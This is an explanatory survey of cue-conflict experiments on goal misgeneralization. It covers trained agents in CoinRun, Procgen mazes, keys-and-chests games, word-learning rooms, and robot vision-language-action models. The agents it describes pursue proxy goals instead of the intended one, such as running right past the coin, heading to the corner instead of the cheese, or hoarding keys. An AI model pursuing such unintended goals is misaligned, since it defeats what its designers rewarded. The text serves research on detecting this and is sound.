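# Cue-conflict experiments on whether agents follow their goal input or its environmental correlates

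## What a cue-conflict experiment tests

A cue-conflict experiment tests which of two signals guides a trained artificial agent, such as a video-game player or robot controller. The signals always agreed during training. At test, the experimenter makes them disagree and records which one the agent's behaviour follows. In the experiments covered here, one signal marks what the agent should pursue. It may be a written instruction, a code, or the sight of the rewarded object itself. The other signal, the correlate, is a feature of the surroundings that happened to accompany the goal, such as the place where an object always lay. An agent that relies on the correlate performs perfectly as long as the two signals agree, so ordinary test scores do not reveal this reliance.

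An agent repeatedly receives an observation, usually an image, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in all these experiments the policy is a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network to collect more reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes. The agents saw a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, could step up, down, left or right, and received a reward of +1 for reaching a particular object and −0.1 for every other step. Many robot policies learn by imitation instead, which means that training adjusts the network to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations. In both cases, the training distribution is the set of situations that occur in training, together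 with how often each one occurs.

A goal-conditioned policy can pursue many goals because it takes the goal as a second input, called the goal input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a set-up in which each episode (one run from start to finish) begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal. The goal stays fixed for the episode, the policy receives it at every step along with the current state, and the reward depends on it.

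The rest of this section uses an invented example. An agent stands in a corridor between a north room and a south room. The environment contains a red ball and a blue ball, and the agent receives the code "red" or "blue". It earns a reward of 1 if the first ball it touches has the named colour, and 0 otherwise. In every training episode, the red ball is in the north room and the blue ball is in the south room. The corridor also has a lamp, irrelevant to the task, that is lit whenever the code is "red" and dark whenever it is "blue".

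### Why training cannot settle what the agent learned

After training, the agent touches the right ball practically every time. It is tempting to conclude that it has learned to use the code, but this does not follow. Write *o* for the observation and *g* for the goal input, and suppose that throughout training *g* = *f*(*o*) for some function *f*. Here *f* is simple: "red" if the lamp burns, "blue" if it does not. Let π(*o*, *g*) be a policy that uses the code. Now construct a policy that never receives the code and puts *f*(*o*) in its place:

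π′(*o*) = π(*o*, *f*(*o*)).

In every training episode *f*(*o*) equals *g*, so the two policies take the same actions, see the same observations and collect the same reward. Neither more training on such episodes nor more careful scoring can distinguish them. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data fit several solutions that behave differently elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) write in *Goal Misgeneralization* that which solution emerges depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some solutions) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the network's parameters.

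The argument has a second version in terms of information, which also covers correlates that are good but not perfect. *LangForce* (2026) applies it to robots that learn by imitation. Let *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) be the uncertainty about the instruction *ℓ* that remains after one has seen the image *v*. What the instruction can add to the prediction of the action *a*, beyond what the image already provides, cannot exceed this amount:

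*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*).

With the lamp, the right-hand side is zero. It would be about 0.08 bits if the lamp were wrong in one episode out of a hundred, and one bit if there were no lamp and both codes were equally common. *APT* (2026) concludes that a policy that receives only the image can bring its training loss, the error that training reduces, to within the right-hand side of what a policy with both inputs can reach.

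*LangForce* concludes that such data prevent a model from learning to depend on the instruction. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, similarly argue that dependence on the goal can emerge only when the goal adds information about what to do. Taken strictly, these claims are too strong, because when two policies do equally well in training, the model could learn either. There is also evidence against the strict reading. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. They gave each a new instruction in simulated scenes whose layout had always revealed the task. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in at most 1% of trials, but π0.5 did so in 28%, so the instruction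 still had some influence on π0.5 even though it had been redundant in those scenes. Earlier training on other data, where instructions mattered more, may be the reason.

### When the code also stands for a room

So far the code's rival has been something outside it. But the code itself is ambiguous. In training "red" went with a colour and, just as reliably, with a room. An agent for which "red" amounts to "go north" uses its goal input on every trial and earns full reward. Together with the lamp this makes four policies that training cannot tell apart. They come apart when the experimenter swaps the balls or reverses the lamp. With the code "red", each policy reaches the following ball:

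| Policy | As in training | Balls swapped | Lamp reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code selects a colour | red | red | red |
| Code selects a room | red | blue | red |
| Lamp selects a colour | red | red | blue |
| Lamp selects a room | red | blue | blue |

The experiment needs both changes. Swapping the balls can show that the agent relies on rooms, but not whether it uses the code or the lamp to choose the room. Reversing the lamp shows which one it uses, but doesn't test whether it would recognize a red ball in the wrong place.

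Robots present the same problem. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs) by swapping the requested object with another without changing the instruction. Five of the six almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. The scene's usual task also took the arm to that spot, so either the instruction or the scene could have determined the movement. The researchers then kept the scene the same and requested a different object. Three of the models still went to the scene's usual spot, which the researchers call a scene shortcut. The other three, π0.5 and two close relatives, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, regardless of what was there now. This is an instruction shortcut, in which the instruction selects a location remembered from training.

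Whether an agent of this kind disobeys depends partly on what "red" is taken to mean. The training episodes alone are consistent with "red" meaning the north room. The designer's reward rule excludes that reading, because it is based on colour and still applies after the swap. Even so, it would be wrong to report that the agent "ignored the code", since the code determined where it went.

### Goals told and goals shown

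In the best-known experiments in this field, the agent receives no input code that specifies its goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) adapted the video game CoinRun for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent earns its reward by touching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. The coin is a goal object, meaning the rewarded thing itself, visible in the scene.

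When the goal is an input, the experimenter can change one word, leave the scene as it was, and see whether the behaviour changes with the word. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this as their criterion for following an instruction in *Encoded but Not in Control*. When the goal is an object in the scene, such as a coin, the experimenter can move the goal only by moving the object, which also changes what the agent sees. The agent may then miss the coin because it does not recognize a coin in an unusual place, rather than because it prefers the end of the level. It also has no instruction to disobey, since reward defined the goal in training and only the sight of the object indicates it at test.

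The two kinds of experiment are less distinct than they look. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, describes a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no discernible reason. The researchers try to explain this by suggesting that subtle features of the environment act as an implicit goal input. On that view, a lamp in a corridor could act as a goal input even though nobody intended it to.

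### The conditions of a full design

The method comes from perception research, in which psychologists give a person two slightly different cues to the same quantity and infer from the answer how much weight the person gives each one. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, applied it to image classifiers. They blended photographs to give each image the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and neural networks classify the results. Among the answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22.1% of the time. As a precaution, the researchers blended only pictures that all four of their main networks had classified correctly, but later critics doubt that this was enough. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in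 *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the textures still carried colour and pieces of outline, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found many blends in which people and networks could hardly recognize one of the two cues.

An agent's behavior on conflict trials is hard to interpret without other trials for comparison, so a full design has four conditions. Agreement trials match the goal input with the correlate, as in training, and measure the agent's normal performance. Conflict trials make the two indicate different goals. Trials with the goal input blanked, by an empty sentence or a row of zeros, measure how well the agent performs with the correlate alone. Trials with the correlate removed test whether the goal input can guide the agent when nothing competes with it.

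Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran all four on VLAs. When they deleted the instruction in scenes whose layout revealed the task, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 98.2% of trials, compared with 98.4% with the instruction. In scenes used for many tasks, deleting the instruction cut the model's success rate from 97.9% to 10.0%. They also repeated a set of conflict trials after removing the target object of the scene's usual task. Across three policies, contact with the instructed object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% of trials. At least part of the earlier failure therefore came from competition with the usual target rather than an inability to use the instruction.

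### Outcomes and accidents

A conflict trial can end with the agent following the goal, following the correlate, doing neither, or touching both objects. In one set of trials by Fang and colleagues, the policy π0 touched the instructed object 70.9% of the time and the usual object 37.1% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100%, so it touched both objects in some trials. Brown and Young avoided this overlap by recording which of two objects the agent reached first, and they separately counted episodes in which it reached neither within 200 steps.

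It also helps to separate an agent's choice of object from its skill in handling it, which Jiang and colleagues did by recording attempts as well as completions. After they changed the instruction in simulated scenes, π0.5 moved toward the original object in 86.5% of trials and completed the original task in 69.5%. The difference comes from failures in handling the object, so the success rate alone would have understated how strongly the model favored the original object.

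A single ratio of goal-following to correlate-following also hides how often the agent follows either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% correct shape answers and 2% correct texture answers gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%, though the first hardly responds to either cue.

An agent may also reach the goal by luck while doing something else, so its score can't be interpreted without knowing how often this happens. Langosco and colleagues estimated the rate in CoinRun by computing how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Xie and Alanwar replaced the instruction with gibberish in a scene used for ten tasks. OpenVLA-OFT still completed the "instructed" task in 10 to 13% of trials, because it carried out the same default task every time and that was sometimes the task being scored. Zhang and colleagues first credited π0.5 with reaching the moved object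 in 42 of 200 trials, but this fell to 29 after they excluded reaches to places where the arm might have gone out of habit.

Suppose the agent in the corridor goes through 200 trials in each of five conditions, half with each code. Each trial runs for a fixed time, and the experimenter records every touch. The numbers are invented and show percentages of trials.

| Condition | Named ball only | Other ball only | Both | Neither |
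|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 96 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Conflict: lamp reversed | 94 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Conflict: balls swapped | 12 | 79 | 4 | 5 |
| Code blanked, lamp as in training | 48 | 47 | 1 | 4 |
| Both balls moved to a courtyard | 9 | 8 | 1 | 82 |

Reversing the lamp makes almost no difference, so the agent is not following the lamp. The blanked trials confirm this, because the agent could have scored perfectly in them by following the lamp alone, but it finds the right ball only 48% of the time. If its recorded paths show that it went north in nearly every blanked trial, it scored 48% only because north is the right room for half the codes.

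Performance collapses when the balls are swapped. In 79% of trials the agent touches only the ball that is now in the room the code used to go with, as expected if the code selects a room. It touches the named ball in another 12%, which might reflect some attention to colour or just luck. To find out, the experimenter could repeat the swapped trials with the named ball invisible to the agent, still counting touches. A rate of 11% would mean that luck is enough to explain the touches, whereas a rate of 1% would mean that the agent does sometimes choose by colour. The courtyard trials suggest luck, since the agent touches the named ball hardly more often than the other when the two are side by side.

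### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Two very different agents could produce the 82% in the courtyard row. One walks to the room that used to go with the code and searches it. The other circles in the corridor because the view is unfamiliar. Neither earns any reward. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They call it a capability failure when the agent no longer behaves competently.

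Shah and colleagues show both a capability failure and a goal failure in a single agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent still avoided every obstacle but pursued the wrong goal, following the partner and collecting repeated penalties that it could observe. The second failure was also worse, since an agent that does nothing incurs no penalties.

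Scoring the same trials a second time, by the goal the agent is suspected of pursuing, can help tell the two apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for game levels where the intended goal and the suspected one, called the proxy goal, require different behaviour. An agent that had simply got lost would score badly on both goals, but with the balls swapped, the agent scores at most 16% by colour and at least 79% by room.

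## Object against position in CoinRun and the cheese maze

In September 2019, before anyone had run an experiment on unintended goals, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed one using mazes. An agent trains on small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end, and then enters a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else. The agent might get lost, find its way to the end as Hubinger intended, or find its way just as competently to the arrow. Hubinger wanted someone to demonstrate the last outcome because it worried him more than an agent getting lost.

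Hubinger predicted that agents would tend towards unintended goals that are easier to pursue than the intended one, or simpler to specify in terms of what the agent sees. In his example, the arrow is visually simple because it is one patch of green, whereas the end of the maze depends on how the walls run. The prediction is therefore that agents will follow the visible object rather than the position. The first agents trained to test the idea followed the position instead.

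Hubinger also warned against rigging the environment. If an experimenter deliberately makes two goals coincide throughout training, it is not very surprising if the agent learns the unintended one. He asked for an environment natural enough to show that the problem also arises when nobody has arranged it. The video game CoinRun nearly met this condition.

### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. The only source of reward is a single coin. A program generates a practically endless supply of levels with widely varying layouts, but the coin is always at the far right, so the rewarded object and its location are perfectly correlated.

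Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels. In training, the coin always stood next to a wall at the right end of the level, and touching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Its network chose each action from a single frame, with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers then placed the coin at random reachable spots and tested the agent without further training. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way.

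An agent that runs through the whole level will often hit the coin by luck. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. On so many levels the gap of 3.6 points is unlikely to be chance, but it could arise without any tendency to go towards the coin. A trained agent survives obstacles that kill the script, so it passes more of the places where a coin might be. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation, and they show their agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

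A script is a crude control because it plays so badly. The invisible-coin baseline that Langosco and colleagues used avoids much of this problem. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level ran past it to the end less often than this baseline implies, so seeing the coin seems to have made some difference. The coin may have attracted the agents slightly, or its unusual position may have led them into trouble, since an agent that dies or gets stuck on the way does not count as having run past the coin.

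Agents trained by different groups show the main result. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on the default game and found that it typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) also tested a CoinRun model that other researchers had trained and published for a different purpose. They reported in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early account of the experiment, that this model also ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only when it happened to hit it. This is closer to what Hubinger had asked for, because nobody had trained that model in order to produce a failure. All these agents were trained only on levels with the coin at the right end, and adding some training levels with the coin elsewhere weakens the effect considerably.

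### Right, the wall or the coin

Moving the coin separates it from everything else at the right end of the level. An agent that runs past the coin could be heading for the end wall, which is tall and easy to see, or just going right. Langosco and colleagues ran two further tests to distinguish these possibilities and got different answers for two parts of the same network.

The agent was trained with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses an actor and a critic. Both are outputs of one network and share most of its image processing. The actor gives the probability of each action, and so determines what the agent does. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the algorithm makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic estimated. After training, the critic no longer affects the agent's behaviour,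 so the agent can walk away from the states that the critic rates highest.

To test the critic, the researchers collected 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. jbkjr and Langosco had earlier followed the critic's estimate through a single episode with the coin moved. They thought it might have responded to the coin, but it rose far more as the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. In training, the coin was always at the wall, so the wall alone was enough to predict the reward.

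To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there or turn back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3%. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just short of the wall, but the agent kept going.

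"Get the coin" is therefore a poor description of both the actor and the critic. "Go to the wall" fits the critic but not the actor, which doesn't stop at the wall. Only "move right" fits what the agent does, and the evidence for it is limited. The view beyond the wall was unlike anything in training, and a network without memory might press right in any unfamiliar scene because that was nearly always the correct action. The test does rule out the wall as the actor's destination, but whether a habit like this should be called a goal is a separate question.

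Examining the network's internals gave less clear results. In a 2020 analysis of a CoinRun agent by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, the coin seemed to raise the critic's estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to the same model with the coin moved, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. One internal feature had appeared to detect coins in ordinary levels, but in the altered levels several features responded to both coins and other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. Hilton replied that the model came from an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the test images were less familiar to it than the experimenters had realised. He added that the experimenters had selected the features using the altered levels, which might have left out one that still responded to coins.

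These objections weaken the internal analysis but not the behavioural result, and Hilton himself had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. Researchers who had examined this agent only in ordinary levels could easily have concluded that it valued the coin.

### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues next tried a version of Hubinger's maze with the roles reversed, so that the object was the goal and its position was the correlate. In Procgen's Maze game, the agent is a mouse that earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which normally lies at a random spot. The researchers fixed the cheese in the top right corner for training. When they put it back at random spots for the test, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The training mazes alone don't determine whether the cheese or the corner is the intended goal.

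Going to a corner is harder to learn than going right. In CoinRun an agent can do well by repeating nearly the same action, but the route to the corner of a randomly generated maze may first lead left or down. jbkjr and Langosco at first attributed both results to a preference for what is simple in terms of actions. A commenter on their post objected that finding the way to a corner is much more complex than always moving right. In a paper published a year later, Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two cases, describing the agent's substitute for the goal as a direction in CoinRun and a location in the maze.

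The disagreement also affects how to test Hubinger's prediction that agents prefer the simpler proxy. Measuring simplicity by what the agent sees favours the arrow, the coin or the cheese, while measuring it by what the agent does favours going right. The prediction is testable only if researchers choose the measure before running the experiment, because any result is compatible with it if they can choose afterwards.

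### Forks in the maze

The corner result changes when the cheese's position varies a little during training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of 15 networks, placing the cheese at random within a square region at the top right. The region was one tile across for the first network and 15 for the last. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied in detail when the network trained with a five-by-five-tile region went to the cheese and when it went to the corner.

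In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so a mouse heading for either one takes the same steps and its moves don't reveal which it is pursuing. The mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. When the cheese lies off the route to the corner, the routes to the two targets run together from the mouse's starting point in the bottom left and split at a single square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. The mouse's moves are uninformative until it reaches that square, where the two targets require different moves.

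The researchers generated 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the old five-by-five region, where finding it would not have tested generalization. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. An earlier blog post by the same team, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gives 69.1% for another sample of mazes with decision squares. Reaching the goal by luck is less of a concern here than in CoinRun, because the cheese is on a different branch from the path to the corner, so a mouse that walks straight to the corner never crosses it.

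So this network followed the object rather than the position in most conflict trials. That doesn't contradict the first maze experiment. Mini and colleagues also looked at the other networks in the series, and the two trained with the smallest regions, one and two tiles across, did not pursue cheese outside the top right. Networks clearly favored position only when the cheese had been in almost the same place throughout training.

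#### Which mazes send the mouse to the cheese

Mini and colleagues then tested whether features of a maze predict the mouse's choice. They used logistic regression, which weights and combines the features to estimate the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. They tried 11 features, mostly distances between pairs of landmarks, and three had a stable effect. Together these three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese. All three were distances, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when they were greater.

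| Distance | Accuracy using this distance alone | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right square, in a straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Cheese attracts the mouse more strongly near the place where cheese used to be, so position influences the mouse even when it goes for the cheese. The corner's distance from the fork, by itself, predicted the choice no better than always guessing "cheese". In the blog post's regression, which combined this distance with others, the mouse was less likely to choose the cheese when the corner was nearer. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because a fork near the corner resembles the situations in which the mouse found cheese during training. They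 suspected a statistical artefact, and their later analysis did not find a stable effect.

Experiments that changed the maze directly support some of these correlations. When Mini and colleagues lengthened the walking route from the decision square to the cheese in one pair of mazes, leaving the straight-line distances unchanged, the mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese. In 2025 *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applied a similar idea more systematically to a rebuilt version of the game, in which the cheese usually lies in the top left corner. The researchers kept one maze's walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Policies handled more of these positions when training had more often shown the cheese away from the corner.

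The effect of straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese is less certain. A mouse that wants its reward soon should care only about the number of steps, since cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. If straight-line distance also matters, the mouse's choice depends partly on how near the cheese looks in the image. But the two distances are highly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs the researchers lost no accuracy by leaving out straight-line distance. Its weight was negative in nine of the 13 networks trained with regions of three tiles or more, zero in three and positive in one. The weights of the other two distances were negative in all 13.

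#### Reading a mixed result

In CoinRun, the rule "go right" predicts what the agent will do almost regardless of where the coin is. No such rule predicts what the five-by-five maze network will do, and its 71.4% score depends partly on the test mazes. The same network would have scored higher if more of the mazes had the cheese near the top right, and lower if the cheese had mostly been in far corners. A figure like this can be compared with one from another experiment only if the test levels are alike.

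The distances help predict the network's choices, so it is not choosing at random with fixed odds of about seven to three either. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails. But a mouse with one fixed set of preferences would also go for near cheese and pass up distant cheese if it valued both the cheese and being near the corner, and valued later rewards less. In this rival explanation, distance matters only as a number of steps, so an effect of straight-line distance from the fork would be evidence against it, but that effect is the least secure of the three.

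Experiments that changed the network's internal activity give better evidence that the cheese and the top-right corner influence the mouse separately. The researchers recorded this activity in the same maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the mouse moved through the maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. They constructed a similar adjustment that drew the mouse towards the top right. Applying both at once produced both effects, which suggests that the network handles the two attractions at least partly separately. However, adding the cheese adjustment did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner adjustment did not make it avoid the corner.

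The internal experiments also show that the network registers the cheese in its new place and uses the information at least some of the time, so failure to see the cheese probably doesn't explain why the mouse walks away from it. About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 sets of values that track the position of the cheese, including in parts of the maze where training never put it. They replaced these values with ones recorded in a different maze. If the cheese in that other maze was somewhere else, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. In some mazes, raising a single value was enough to send the mouse to a spot with no cheese, though this worked less well far from the route to the top right.

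"Cheese or corner" oversimplifies the mouse's behavior. In some mazes the mouse reaches neither, and it often stops short of the corner. In one maze it comes within three tiles of the cheese and then leaves for the top right. In their blog post, the researchers warn that the network's goals are not just some combination of getting cheese and going to the top right, and admit that they at first dismissed the mazes that didn't fit as exceptions.

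### Keys and chests

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the correlate is a place where the reward happened to be. In 2019, a few days after Hubinger's proposal, Matthew Barnett suggested an environment where the correlate is a means to the reward. An agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests. It earns a reward for every chest it opens, and each opening uses up one key. Keys earn nothing in themselves, and their correlation with reward is imperfect because an unused key is worthless.

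Barnett proposed to train the agent where chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. Keys are then hard to find, and an agent that seeks only keys will come across chests anyway. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce. He expected an agent with the wrong goal to spend its time gathering keys and to open few chests or none.

Langosco and colleagues built this game, with twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in testing. The result was milder than Barnett's prediction. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. This delayed the reward but didn't necessarily lose it. Occasionally the agent did worse, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it has already collected.

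The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter on the 2021 post wondered whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" would fit as well. Barnett had suggested deciding such questions by comparing the trained agent with two scripted ones, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible.

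*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes close to this by scoring its agents on both goals. Its version has three keys and ten chests in most training levels, and ten keys and three chests at test. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent can open at most three chests either way, and a fall in reward at test can't be due to a lower maximum. When levels like those at test were rare in training, agents trained by the standard method earned little reward from chests at test but still scored highly on the proxy goal of collecting keys.

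## Colour against shape and location

The CoinRun and cheese maze experiments tested an object against a position. Experimenters can also test two features of the same object against each other. An agent trained to reach yellow lines could be tracking either the colour or the shape, so the experimenter offers it two new objects, one that shares only the colour and one that shares only the shape. Such tests have given contradictory results, and much of the contradiction comes from differences in what the agents had learned before and what they could see.

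### A black pencil called "dax"

Children who hear a new word for an unfamiliar object tend to assume that the word refers to the object's shape rather than its colour, size or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) repeated the classic shape-bias experiment with an artificial agent whose goal input was a single word.

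The agent started at one end of a simulated room, with two rotating objects at the other end. It received a first-person image of the room, 84 by 84 pixels, and a word such as "pencil" or "blue". It earned 10 points for bumping into the matching object and lost 10 for bumping into the other. The episode ended at the first bump or after 100 steps.

Most words had a clear meaning. A shape word went with objects of every colour and a colour word with objects of every shape, so only one feature predicted the reward. But the nonsense word "dax" always went with a black pencil, and the agent never saw a pencil or anything black in any other context, so "dax" could mean "pencil", "black" or both. In the test, the agent received "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. It had not seen blue things or forks before, so it had no other name for either object.

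As with the code "red" in the corridor, the agent obeys the word whichever object it chooses, so the test shows only what the word stands for to the agent. Choosing the fork is therefore not a mistake, although a child would probably choose the pencil.

Hill and colleagues trained agents on three vocabularies and measured the bias over 1,000 test episodes, during which the agents did not learn.

| Shape words taught | Colour words taught | Preferred object for "dax" |
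|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Black fork (strong colour bias) |
| 8 | 8 | Black fork (colour bias) |
| 20 | 0 | Blue pencil (shape bias) |

The first result is unsurprising, since these agents had only ever needed colour. The second is more informative because agents taught eight shape words must have learned to tell some shapes apart, yet they still extended "dax" by colour. Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent receives colour directly, as numbers for each pixel, but has to work out shape from many pixels together. If shape and colour words are equally common, specialising in colour may increase reward faster. They did not test this explanation separately.

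The third vocabulary has more shape words than the second and no colour words, so the experiment can't show which change reversed the bias. It also can't show whether an agent with 20 shape words and eight colour words would choose the pencil. It does show that the same kind of network can acquire either bias, depending on the words it has learned.

In an earlier study, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave a similar test to an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each picture of an object, the network had to pick the better match from two others, one with the same shape and one with the same colour. It chose the shape match in 68% of cases with photographs from psychology experiments and in 97% with pictures from the web. Hill and colleagues attribute this preference for shape to the training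 data, since ImageNet has many more categories defined by shape than by colour. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to confirm this explanation, but the reversal between vocabularies supports it, because the architecture was the same for both vocabularies.

Hill and colleagues trained 16 copies of each agent with varying settings, and the "dax" scores are averages over the best five. An average can show that a group of agents leans towards colour, but not whether every agent does. An average near zero could come from five undecided agents, or from some that always chose the fork and others that always chose the pencil. This difference matters in the next two experiments.

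### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues tested colour against shape in an agent that had no goal input. They replaced the cheese in the Procgen maze with a yellow diagonal line and trained the agent to reach it. The line appeared at a random place in each maze, so position could not serve as a correlate. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both at random places.

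The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. The researchers concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than shape. With that many trials, chance could easily shift the figure by about six percentage points in either direction, which is far too little to change the conclusion.

The 89% excludes mazes in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, and so would have touched the line whatever it was looking for. Langosco and colleagues do not mention excluding mazes in which the gem lay on the way to the line. An agent looking for the line would have touched the gem first in those mazes, so if they were included, they may have inflated the figure somewhat.

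A more serious problem is that the agent often could not see the line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) re-examined the experiment using the original code. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide, and a thin diagonal line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about 50% of the time and the bulkier gem only about 20% of the time. Even when the objects were visible, they took up only one to four coloured pixels.

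Suppose an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses at random if it can see both or neither. The gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, so by a rough calculation this agent would go to the gem in 50% + (80% − 50%)/2 = 65% of them. An agent that went to the line whenever it was visible would reach the gem first in at most about half of the levels, apart from those where it ran into the gem by accident on the way. The observed 89% is well above both figures, so the agent did favour the gem over the line. But in about half of the levels it was not choosing between a colour and a shape, because the line was missing from its picture.

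The pictures had smaller flaws too. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. Because the line often disappeared during training, the agent also needed some way of finding a goal it couldn't see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, as well as going towards the line when it was visible.

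### A hundred agents from the same procedure

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game. Every maze was five squares by five, which kept the objects visible. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, so a yellow gem matched a yellow line exactly. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. In the test, touching either object ended the episode.

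Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so the researchers could train many. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and the mazes it trains on. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test mazes.

To measure how often an agent touches an object by accident, the researchers used an invisible object, like the invisible coin in CoinRun. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on it about 20% of the time. An agent that always seeks the gem would therefore touch the gem first in only about 80% of mazes. A score of 80% means a full preference for one object, 50% means no preference and 20% means a full preference for the other. A score well above 80% suggests that the agent steers around the other object.

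The experiments also measured average episode length to check whether the agents were still competent. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. If an agent needs close to 96 steps, its "preference" may only reflect which object it happened to reach first.

The original result recurred with a red line and a yellow gem. Most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, although several equally competent ones had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents were no longer competent.

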